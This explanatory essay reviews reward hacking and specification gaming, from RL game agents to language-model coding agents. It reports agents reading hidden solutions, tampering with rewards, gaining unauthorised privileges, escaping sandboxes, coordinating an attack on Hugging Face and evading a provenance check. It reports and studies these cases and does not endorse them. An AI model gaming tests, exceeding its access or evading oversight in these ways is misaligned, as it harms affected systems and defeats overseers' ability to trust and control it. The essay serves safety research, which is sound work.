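In a typical programming training task, the model gets a software project, a description of something to fix or add, and tools for reading and changing files. Hidden tests then determine the reward. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) points out that this method scales well because it needs no human judgement. But anything that makes the tests pass earns the reward.

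*Coding or Cheating?* looked at how leading models approached especially hard tasks of this kind. Some searched the project's saved history for the finished solution. If there was no usable history, they sometimes searched the rest of the computer for a newer copy of the program or the hidden tests. Models differed a lot in whether they did this and how far they went, and some recognised that they were in a benchmark and carried on.

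How often models cheat depends heavily on the model and the task. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which tests agents that use tools, found exploit rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with GPT-4o at 0.9%. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was unusual in that its makers applied RL directly to a base model, without first training it on examples of good answers. That may have contributed to its high rate, but one model isn't enough evidence to tell. DeepSeek-R1-Zero and OpenAI's o1 sometimes tried to change a task's constraints, especially in harder versions of the tasks.

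*EvilGenie* (2025) tested three commercial coding agents and found that cheating was far more common when the problem description was ambiguous. All three still cheated sometimes on 145 problems with unambiguous descriptions. Cheating became rarer over time among Anthropic's reasoning models, so more capable models don't necessarily cheat more.

#### How training changes the rate

*Countdown-Code* (2026) trained small models on a number puzzle in which cheating was possible, then tested them on HumanEval, a standard set of short programming problems. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's exploit rate on HumanEval rose from 3% before this training to 38% after fine-tuning on generated examples and then RL. The rate also rose in the other two models tested. The cheats that worked in the puzzle were different from the ones that worked on HumanEval, so the models had learned something more general than a particular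 trick.

Researchers who study such exploits often tell the model about them instead of waiting for it to find them. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) described ways to cheat in a model's instructions or in made-up documents that it trained on. The model then learned to cheat during RL on a selection of Anthropic's own programming tasks. To the researchers' surprise, it also began to fake good behaviour and cooperate with malicious users, although the training had rewarded neither.

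*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) uses a similar method with four open models and 500 steps of RL. Two checkers test each program. The reward comes from a leaky checker, which a program can fool, and a strict checker is used only for auditing. If the pass rate rises on the leaky checker but not on the strict one, the model is learning to cheat. A designer with only the leaky checker sees only a rising score, as the StarCraft II team did.

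### Why impossible tasks teach cheating

Many of these experiments use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a policy-gradient method in which the model attempts the same task several times. The advantage of attempt *i* is

A_i = (r_i − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If a task is impossible to solve honestly and one of 16 attempts cheats successfully, the mean reward is 1/16 and the standard deviation is about 0.24. The cheating attempt gets an advantage of about +3.9, and each of the 15 honest attempts gets a slightly negative one. On a task where half of the attempts succeed, a successful cheat gets only +1, the same as an honest solution. Training therefore reinforces a successful cheat almost four times as strongly on the impossible task, where no honest attempt is rewarded.

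This fits what the companies report. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that tasks that allow cheating, or can't be solved without it, contribute disproportionately to bad behaviour. The company paused changes to its training tasks for about a month in April 2026 and flagged more than 10% of the tasks as exploitable, broken, misconfigured or otherwise faulty. In February it had discarded three days of training because the model was gaming its rewards. For example, the model had learned to add excessive disclaimers to its answers to earn a reward meant for honesty.

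OpenAI describes two cases from its own training runs in a technical report on a security incident in July 2026. In one, an agent had to recreate software that it could test but not see. It found a way to reach the original and copied it. In the other, an agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp, but the page had no way to set one. The agent explored the system, gained privileges it should not have had, and used them to change the timestamp. Both agents received the full positive reward, so the algorithm reinforced what they had done.

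The second case resembles hide-and-seek more than cheating on a test. The agent produced the result the instructions asked for, using an affordance the designers had not noticed. OpenAI acknowledges that the boundary is hard to draw in training, because users sometimes want the agent to find a hidden shortcut.

Anthropic trained a model on 80 of its real tasks that were open to cheating, to see where such training leads. In later simulated tests, the model broke out of its simulated enclosure, attacked other simulated systems and tampered with its own reward. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models went nearly as far. *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Anthropic's longer account of the experiment, presents the model as a plausible result of ordinary training without the effort to prevent cheating. The before-and-after comparison makes this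 better evidence than a rising trend within a single run, although the researchers chose flawed tasks on purpose and another language model made up the tools' responses.

### Agents that left their test environments

In July 2026, during a test of hacking skills, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been isolated found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, infers in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring worked, while OpenAI describes them as looking for the solutions. Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests run by outside organisations. Its preliminary explanation is that the models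 talked themselves into treating real systems as simulated and pursued a narrow task recklessly.

The evidence suggests that the OpenAI agents picked up a habit in training of looking for some other way to pass, and that they planned the particular method on the spot.

The evidence for the habit comes from OpenAI's review of the main model's training runs. Cheating and out-of-bounds probing both sometimes earned reward, and they became more common during training. In rare cases, agents also learned to leave messages for one another in shared systems. This does not prove that the training caused the attack, but Anthropic's experiment with the 80 tasks shows that such training can produce similar behaviour.

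The attack was too specific to be a habit. METR describes agents that handed out assignments, pooled their results and risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group. They spent much of their effort trying to fool a check on how they had obtained their answers. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented that check in this test. The agents had inferred it from a published description of the test, so they were acting on something they had read rather than on a reward they had received.

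A task was nearly 50 times as likely to come up in the agents' discussions with one another if no model had ever solved it. According to OpenAI, these unsolved tasks made up 198 of the test's 898 tasks but 93% of those discussed. Agents were also more likely to join in the longer they had been working.

Instructions and software setup strongly affected how the models behaved. OpenAI later built a test of how readily a model attacks the systems around it during this kind of task. The rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT product. Anthropic now advises testers to state limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as facts ("You do not have internet access"). In the Claude incidents, the models were wrongly told that they had no internet access, which may have made them doubt that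 the systems they reached were real.

It is less clear how far Claude acted from habit and how far from a plan. Anthropic suspects that flawed training tasks were partly responsible, but says they were not the only cause. In a later assessment, it wrote that its checks before release had given no warning of behaviour this serious. It has since added a test of what a model does when the set-up is faulty and the rules permit no solution.

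### Knowledge in place of trials

The hide-and-seek players needed millions of games for each new strategy, but a language model can need far fewer to find an exploit. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) puts a deliberate loophole into simple text games and has a model play a series of them, with access to a record of its earlier games. Three models played 20 series each. They often needed several games, with some wins and losses, before they found the loophole. Once a model had used it, it almost always used it again. Two other models never exploited it in this set-up.

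The networks were not trained during these games, so their parameters stayed the same. The discovery stayed in the text that the model read before its next move. A hide-and-seek agent had to succeed with a trick many times before using it regularly, but a language model can write down what worked and reuse it immediately.

Prior knowledge also reduces the number of actions an agent has to try. A model trained on text about software projects has learned that they keep a version history, which may contain the solution it needs. RL then only has to make the model more likely to look there, which might take a few hundred updates.

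A model's knowledge includes what people mean by a task as well as how computers work, but Dharna and colleagues argue that this knowledge hasn't removed the exploits and can help the search find them, as it did for the NetHack agent that learned to hallucinate its goal. The right kind of human example did, however, keep a Minecraft agent away from a glitch. The coding agents that noted they were in a benchmark and cheated anyway support the argument, because they had the relevant knowledge but their reward had depended on the tests.

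Agents with prior knowledge still need to search. Nobody had written down the weaknesses that the OpenAI agents needed, and OpenAI says the agents found and used some that were previously unknown. To get that far, they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over about five days, many of them reports of what they had tried. This took a lot of trial and error, but each trial started from a guess about how the system worked, and the agents could tell one another what they had learned.

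## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The learners in these cases range from simulated fins that moved at random to language models that had access to information about the test used to evaluate them. The table compares twelve cases.

| Case and learner | Actions | What the behaviour exploited | Trials | Prior knowledge | Was the reward at fault? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
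| Sims's swimmers, evolutionary search | Forces at the joints | Errors in adding up motion | About 300 creatures per generation | None | No | More accurate arithmetic |
| Evolved radio, evolutionary search | Switches on a real circuit board | Signals from nearby computers | 20 runs, about 125 tests per second | None | Partly | None reported |
| Boat race, RL | Steering | Targets that reappear | Not reported | None | Yes | None reported |
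| Q*bert bug, evolution strategy | Joystick moves | A scoring bug that the researchers could not explain | 10 hours on 400 processors | None | No | None reported |
| Box surfing, RL | Move, grab, lock | A push that works off the ground | About 380 million games | None | No | None by the designers |
| StarCraft II hand-over, RL | Orders to army units | Built-in AI outside the controlled area | Not reported | None | No | New boundary rule |
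| Doom fireballs, evolution strategy | Dodging | Errors in a learned copy of the game | Not reported | A model trained on 10,000 recorded games | No | More random predictions |
| Tokamak, RL | Voltages of 19 coils | Coils meant for another purpose | 5,000 simulators, usually for one to three days | None | It left out mechanical strain | Coils removed, controller retrained |
| Minecraft phantom table, RL | Keyboard and mouse | A glitch in the recipe book | Not reported | 70,000 hours of video | Partly | Extra training on early-game video avoided it |
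| NetHack hallucination, RL | Game commands | A success check based on appearance | Not reported | A language model's preferences | Yes | Stricter success check |
| Altered timestamp, language model with RL | Running programs | Privileges the agent should not have had | Not reported | Text and code | It covered only the result | None reported |
| Planted loopholes, language model with notes | Moves in text games | A deliberate loophole | Often several games | Text and code | No | Instructions to obey the rules helped partly |

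Six of the table's twelve rows give no trial count, so the 380 million games of hide-and-seek may not be typical. In Feldt's aircraft-brake experiment, for example, an exploit of an arithmetic overflow appeared almost immediately.

The reward was clearly at fault in only two cases and played some part in four more. In the other six, a designer rereading the scoring rule would probably have found nothing wrong with it. When designers responded, they mostly fixed one specific thing after a person noticed the behaviour.

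### Four conditions that recur

Reinforcement learning and evolutionary search make a behaviour more common only after it has happened and scored well. An agent will therefore pick up an unplanned use of its actions only if it is still learning and that use raises its score. The steps leading to that use must also raise its score, and failures along the way must not lower it much.

An agent can learn without changes to its network. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, the models used a record of their earlier games to help find planted loopholes while their networks stayed fixed. An agent that is no longer training and has no such record can still repeat an exploit it learned before, as the trained Q*bert network did in 8 of its 30 test games.

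In language models, a habit of exploiting flaws can also spread from the training tasks to new ones. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that RL training for reasoning substantially raises the rate at which models later exploit flaws in a range of test environments, while letting them reason for longer raises it only slightly.

The peg-insertion experiments by Tang and colleagues test whether an exploit must affect the reward for a policy to learn it. Once overlaps between peg and socket no longer increased the reward, training stopped leading the policy towards them, although the physics engine still allowed them.

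An exploit also has to score better than the alternatives, so a loophole gains a model little in a game it can easily win. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, most of the five models tested used the loophole more often as the games got harder.

*MONA* (2025) tests what happens when an exploit takes more steps to reach. In its simulated grid, an agent pushes boxes into a hole, and the exploit requires it to block a camera first. The researchers varied whether blocking the camera took one, two or three boxes. They also varied the *optimization horizon* h, which is how far ahead training looks when it judges an action:

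credit for the action at step t = r_t + r_{t+1} + … + r_{t+h}

With a horizon of h steps, the agent's first push of the first box gets no credit for the exploit's reward if that reward arrives more than h steps later. When the exploit needed more boxes, the agent failed to learn it even at longer horizons. Enlarging the whole grid made little difference because it also lengthened the route to the intended behaviour.

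When failures are quick and harmless, it is usually because the trials run in simulation. The evolved radio was tested on a real board, but those tests were also quick, and a bad circuit did no damage. Failing can also lose too much reward to be worth the risk, which may be why the four-legged robot stopped halfway across a slope.

Many training runs meet all four of these conditions and produce no exploit, but people rarely report those runs. To find out what makes exploits more likely, researchers have to compare agents that differ in only one respect.

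### Changing one ability at a time

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, made such comparisons in four simulated environments: road traffic, a pandemic, insulin treatment and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on a *proxy reward*, a flawed stand-in for what the designers want, and separately measured the *true reward*. Of the nine proxies they tested, some gave the right goals the wrong weights, some measured the wrong quantity, and one measured the right quantity but only in part of the road network.

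In the traffic simulation, the agent sets the acceleration of a few cars among simulated human drivers. Pan and colleagues rounded each acceleration to the nearest multiple of a number ε, so a smaller ε gave the agent finer control. As control became finer, the proxy reward stayed about level and the true reward fell.

Good driving was still possible with finer control, despite this drop. Halving ε keeps every acceleration that was available before, so the best achievable true reward cannot fall. But training searches for a high proxy reward, and among the extra policies it found one that scored about as well on the proxy and worse on the true goal.

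Larger networks had a similar effect. On a highway where cars join from a ramp, one proxy rewarded high average speed instead of short journey times. Agents with small networks let their cars merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly, while agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp.

Suppose 20 cars are travelling at 25 metres per second and another car is on the ramp. If it merges, all 21 cars will travel at 23 metres per second. If it stops on the ramp, the average speed will be 500/21, or about 23.8. Stopping therefore scores better on the proxy, average speed, even though the person in the stopped car never arrives.

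Pan and colleagues varied the number of network parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the environment. The true reward fell in five of the nine set-ups as the networks grew. In four of those five, it dropped sharply at a certain size as the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour. A designer would not have foreseen the drop from the trend among smaller networks.

The researchers also tried to detect bad agents by comparing their actions with those of a trusted agent. Every method did about as well as random guessing on at least one task.

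More training and better information could also lower the true reward. In Riverraid, where the player flies a plane along a river, one proxy reward gave too little weight to smooth movement. The true reward rose at first and then fell as training continued. In the pandemic simulation, more testing gave the agent a better picture of infections, but the true reward tended to fall slightly while the proxy reward stayed about the same.

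Some of these results depend on what the researchers chose as the true goal. Pan and colleagues found that agents with larger networks gave simulated diabetes patients more insulin, which reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar. They counted this as a failure because the true reward was the patient's expected cost. At their prices of $0.32 per unit of insulin and $1,350 per emergency visit, the extra insulin saves money only if preventing one visit takes fewer than about 4,200 extra units. A patient who could afford the insulin might prefer the larger network's treatment.

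Proxy and true reward usually rose and fell together, so the proxies were not obviously bad. But the correlation was weaker in trained agents than in agents at the start of training, so a designer who checked the proxy only on early agents would have overestimated how well it worked.

#### The plane that stayed put

Another Riverraid proxy rewarded the agent for surviving longer and shooting less. The true reward was the game's score. Agents with larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more points for passing checkpoints, so the proxy worked well.

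Some agents, however, found a bug that stops the plane at the start of the level while the simulator keeps running, so the agent can survive without shooting. Pan and colleagues do not say how many agents found the bug or whether larger networks found it more often, so this is another anecdote about an environment flaw, even though it comes from a controlled study.

### More precision is not more actuators

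The traffic experiment changed how precisely an agent could use an actuator it already had. A car with finer control of its acceleration can still only change its speed, whereas a car that gains a radio might affect other drivers in new ways. The results suggest that extra options can lower the true reward, but they don't show how quickly the danger grows with each added actuator.

Some newer studies change which actions or tools an agent has. *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025) trained agents to navigate simulated app screens with only two actions, clicking and declaring the task complete, so that the researchers could study navigation by itself. They then tested the agents on screenshots of real software, adding actions for waiting, scrolling and typing. The test compared each choice with a reference answer, so it could not show whether an agent would find an exploit with the new actions.

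A new tool can also let an agent influence the information used to compute its reward. *Proof-of-Use* (2025) describes this problem in research agents that call search engines, web browsers and databases, and names the resulting exploits *tool-call hacking*. A game character that gets an extra move usually has no such influence over its score.

*The Troy Moment* (2026) gives language-model agents an impossible task and varies what they know when they decide what to do, including what other agents have done, whether there is a punishment and which actions are available. It studies the decisions of existing models, not what they would learn from training with more actions. It also cites an audit by Kissane and colleagues, which found that access to code repositories, tools and deployment resources can materially change how coding agents behave in tests.

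A direct test would be to train otherwise identical agents with, say, two, four and eight tools and count the exploits each group finds. No one seems to have published such a comparison yet.

### Can an agent misuse a control it knows nothing about?

*AI Safety, Anthropomorphizing, and Action Spaces*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, defends a version of the view that an agent with narrow knowledge would be harmless with a new control because it wouldn't know how to use it. The post asks why AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, never arranges its stones to spell a death threat and frighten its opponent into resigning, even though the rules of Go would allow it.

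The post argues that neither more computing power nor a larger board would make AlphaGo do this, because its model of the game doesn't include human psychology. The same reasoning applies to a program that recommends shares and can request pages from Wikipedia. If its model of web requests doesn't include security flaws, it won't look for one, even if there is one it could exploit.

Readers of the post replied that the outcome depends on the training. One expected AlphaGo to learn intimidation reasonably well if it had trained against very accurate simulations of people. Another suggested testing this by adding a cheat code that lets a player win by spelling a certain word on the board.

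A longer code is harder for a learner to find. Suppose the word takes 40 stones, and each of the 40 points they occupy has a 40% chance of holding one of the player's stones at the end of a random game. If the points are independent, the chance of filling all 40 is 0.4⁴⁰, or about 1 in 8 million billion. A learner would practically never find the word unless it also earned some reward for completing parts of it. If the code were a single stone, the learner would win by accident in 40% of games and soon learn to do so on purpose.

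The hide-and-seek experiment is strong evidence that agents can learn by trial and error, because the players began with no information about boxes or ramps and learned to use both. AlphaGo's case is different because threats never help it win in training, where it plays against copies of itself that can't be frightened.

The tokamak controller reverses the argument from ignorance, because an agent's ignorance can make damage as a side effect more likely. In an interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues, Riedmiller points out that the controller used the coils because it knew nothing of the strain that would have put off a human engineer. An agent can cause this kind of damage without any knowledge of people or practice on them, whereas a threat requires one or the other because it works only if it is aimed at a person's fears.

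#### How far trial and error can go

Learning by trial and error may take too long. By the time surfing appeared, the agents had played 380 million games, totalling about 91 billion steps. A single agent acting once per second would need about 2,900 years to take that many steps. At the tokamak's rate of 10,000 actions per second, it would need about 15 weeks of continuous operation, but the plasma in the main demonstration lasted less than a second. An agent with narrow knowledge, slow equipment and no simulator is therefore unlikely to discover anything as intricate as surfing.

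General knowledge can't always replace trial and error. *GUI Exploration Lab* gave its icons random names so that models could not infer the icons' functions. GPT-4o, which had no training in this environment, reached the right screen on the first attempt in only 1.7% of interactive tests. A model with 7 billion parameters reached 14.3% after being trained on examples, and 17.5% with RL on about 90,000 interactions. For targets seven steps away, RL raised success from 0.3% to 2.9%.

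Learning by trial and error also depends on resets. A simulated robot can fall a million times and start again undamaged, while a real machine may break on the first bad trial. Breaking prevents the agent from learning a harmful trick, but it may also be the outcome the designers wanted to avoid.

The agent also learns only what raises its reward, so it will not learn most of the things its actuators could do. A player that can lock boxes, for example, will not learn to arrange them in a pretty pattern. But this does little to prevent side effects that the reward ignores, such as strain on a machine.

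Finally, an agent's knowledge may not stay narrow. *Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics* lists a system's input and output channels among the factors that influence whether it has a model of itself and how rich that model is. Giving an agent a camera it can turn adds a new way to act and to learn about its surroundings, perhaps including its own body. Designers who rely on the agent's ignorance would have to check that it is still ignorant after they add the camera.

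### What anecdotes can't count

The best-known cases come mainly from two collections, and neither is a random sample. Lehman and colleagues asked for stories on mailing lists for digital evolution researchers. They received 90 submissions and chose 32, which they call a "greatest hits" collection. Dharna and colleagues present 26 cases, 16 of them newly documented by the scientists involved. Neither collection records how many experiments produced no surprises, so neither can be used to estimate how often surprises occur.

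The number of submissions depends on three unknown quantities:

submissions = experiments × share with a surprise × share of surprises reported

If there were 100,000 experiments, 90 submissions could mean that 0.1% produced a surprise and 90% of those researchers wrote in, or that 10% produced a surprise and 0.9% wrote in. The collection would look the same in both cases, although the rate of surprises differs by a factor of 100.

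The selection of cases could be misleading in either direction. Funny or dramatic exploits are more likely to get into a collection than dull ones, which may make exploits seem more inventive than they usually are. But Lehman and colleagues note that researchers often treat such behaviour as a nuisance, fix the bug and never publish it. Some researchers probably never notice an exploit because the reward is rising as they hoped.

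Lehman and colleagues acknowledge that what surprises one researcher may not surprise another, and they warn readers about hindsight bias, the tendency to think afterwards that an event was predictable. The people who wrote the rule that lets players push themselves along in mid-air did not foresee box surfing, though it seems almost inevitable once someone has explained the rule.

Dharna and colleagues conclude that unexpected behaviour is commonplace in modern AI. Their cases better support the claim that it occurs in many kinds of system, including evolved circuits, game players and language models. To show that it is commonplace, they would need to know how often systems behave as expected.

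To measure how often exploits occur, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, ran automatic detectors on 15,247 training episodes from 15 environments. They found far more exploits under some reward designs than others, depending on how often the agent received a reward and how well the reward matched the true goal. Their countermeasures reduced the frequency of exploits by up to 54.6% in controlled tests.

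However, that is only about 1,000 episodes per environment, so this method would almost certainly miss an exploit that takes millions of episodes to appear. Automatic detectors also tend to find the kinds of exploit their designers thought of.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews two experiments on reward hacking in language models and finds a weak but consistent sign of it. In one, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models in a series of environments that were increasingly easy to game. Some models then rewrote their own reward function without being trained to. This happened in less than 1% of attempts in new environments, but further training against gaming did not eliminate it.

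According to the review, such a series of environments may not arise naturally. Even so, a cheating rate below 1% can matter in RL. If a model cheats in 0.5% of a million training attempts, the algorithm has 5,000 examples to reinforce.

### Did the agent want to cheat?

For most of the cases, it is enough to say that the training update favoured the behaviour, though people often say that these agents cheated or wanted to win at any cost. The Q*bert network received only screen images, which didn't show which points the designers wanted it to earn. Dharna and colleagues make the same point about NetHack agents that stayed on the early levels and killed monsters for points without knowing that anyone objected.

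Even behaviour that looks like deliberate deception can arise without a plan. Dharna and colleagues retell an experiment by Wilke and colleagues (2001) with computer programs that copied themselves and mutated. To prevent mutations that sped up copying, the researchers tested each mutant separately and discarded any that copied itself faster than its parent. Copying speeds eventually rose anyway, because the programs had evolved to detect the test's inputs and stop copying until the test was over. Selection is enough to explain this, since the only fast programs to survive were those that happened to stop during the test.

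Saying that an agent wants something can still be useful if it predicts what the agent will do in a new situation. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes an experiment in which agents earned rewards for opening boxes and needed one key for each box. During training, there were more boxes than keys. When the researchers made keys outnumber boxes, the agents kept collecting keys, most of which were now useless. Saying that the agents wanted keys predicts this better than saying they wanted reward.

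Ngo and colleagues also give a stricter definition, under which a policy plans towards a goal if it consistently chooses behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to outcomes the policy favours. The agent PlaNet does something close to this. Before each action, it generates many possible action sequences, uses a learned model to predict where each would lead, and estimates the reward.

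Like most of the other agents in the table, the hide-and-seek players had no separate planning step. A single network could learn to plan without one, but Ngo and colleagues say it is an open question how much such networks do so. The hiders were no better at building a shelter around a cylinder than a network trained from scratch, which is weak evidence that they had no general goal of enclosing things.

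The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face worked hard to fool a check they had only read about. No earlier reward in that test could have taught them to beat it, so a plan explains their effort in a way that the reinforcement-learning update cannot.

Cheating also implies that an agent knows the rule it is breaking, which instructions can partly test. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, telling models to obey the rules reduced their use of the loopholes but did not end it. Instructions that put the models under stress made little difference. The drop in loophole use shows that designers can influence these agents by telling them what is forbidden, which was never possible with the Q*bert network. It doesn't prove that the models understood the rule as a person would, because any change in the instructions can alter the probabilities of what a language model writes next.
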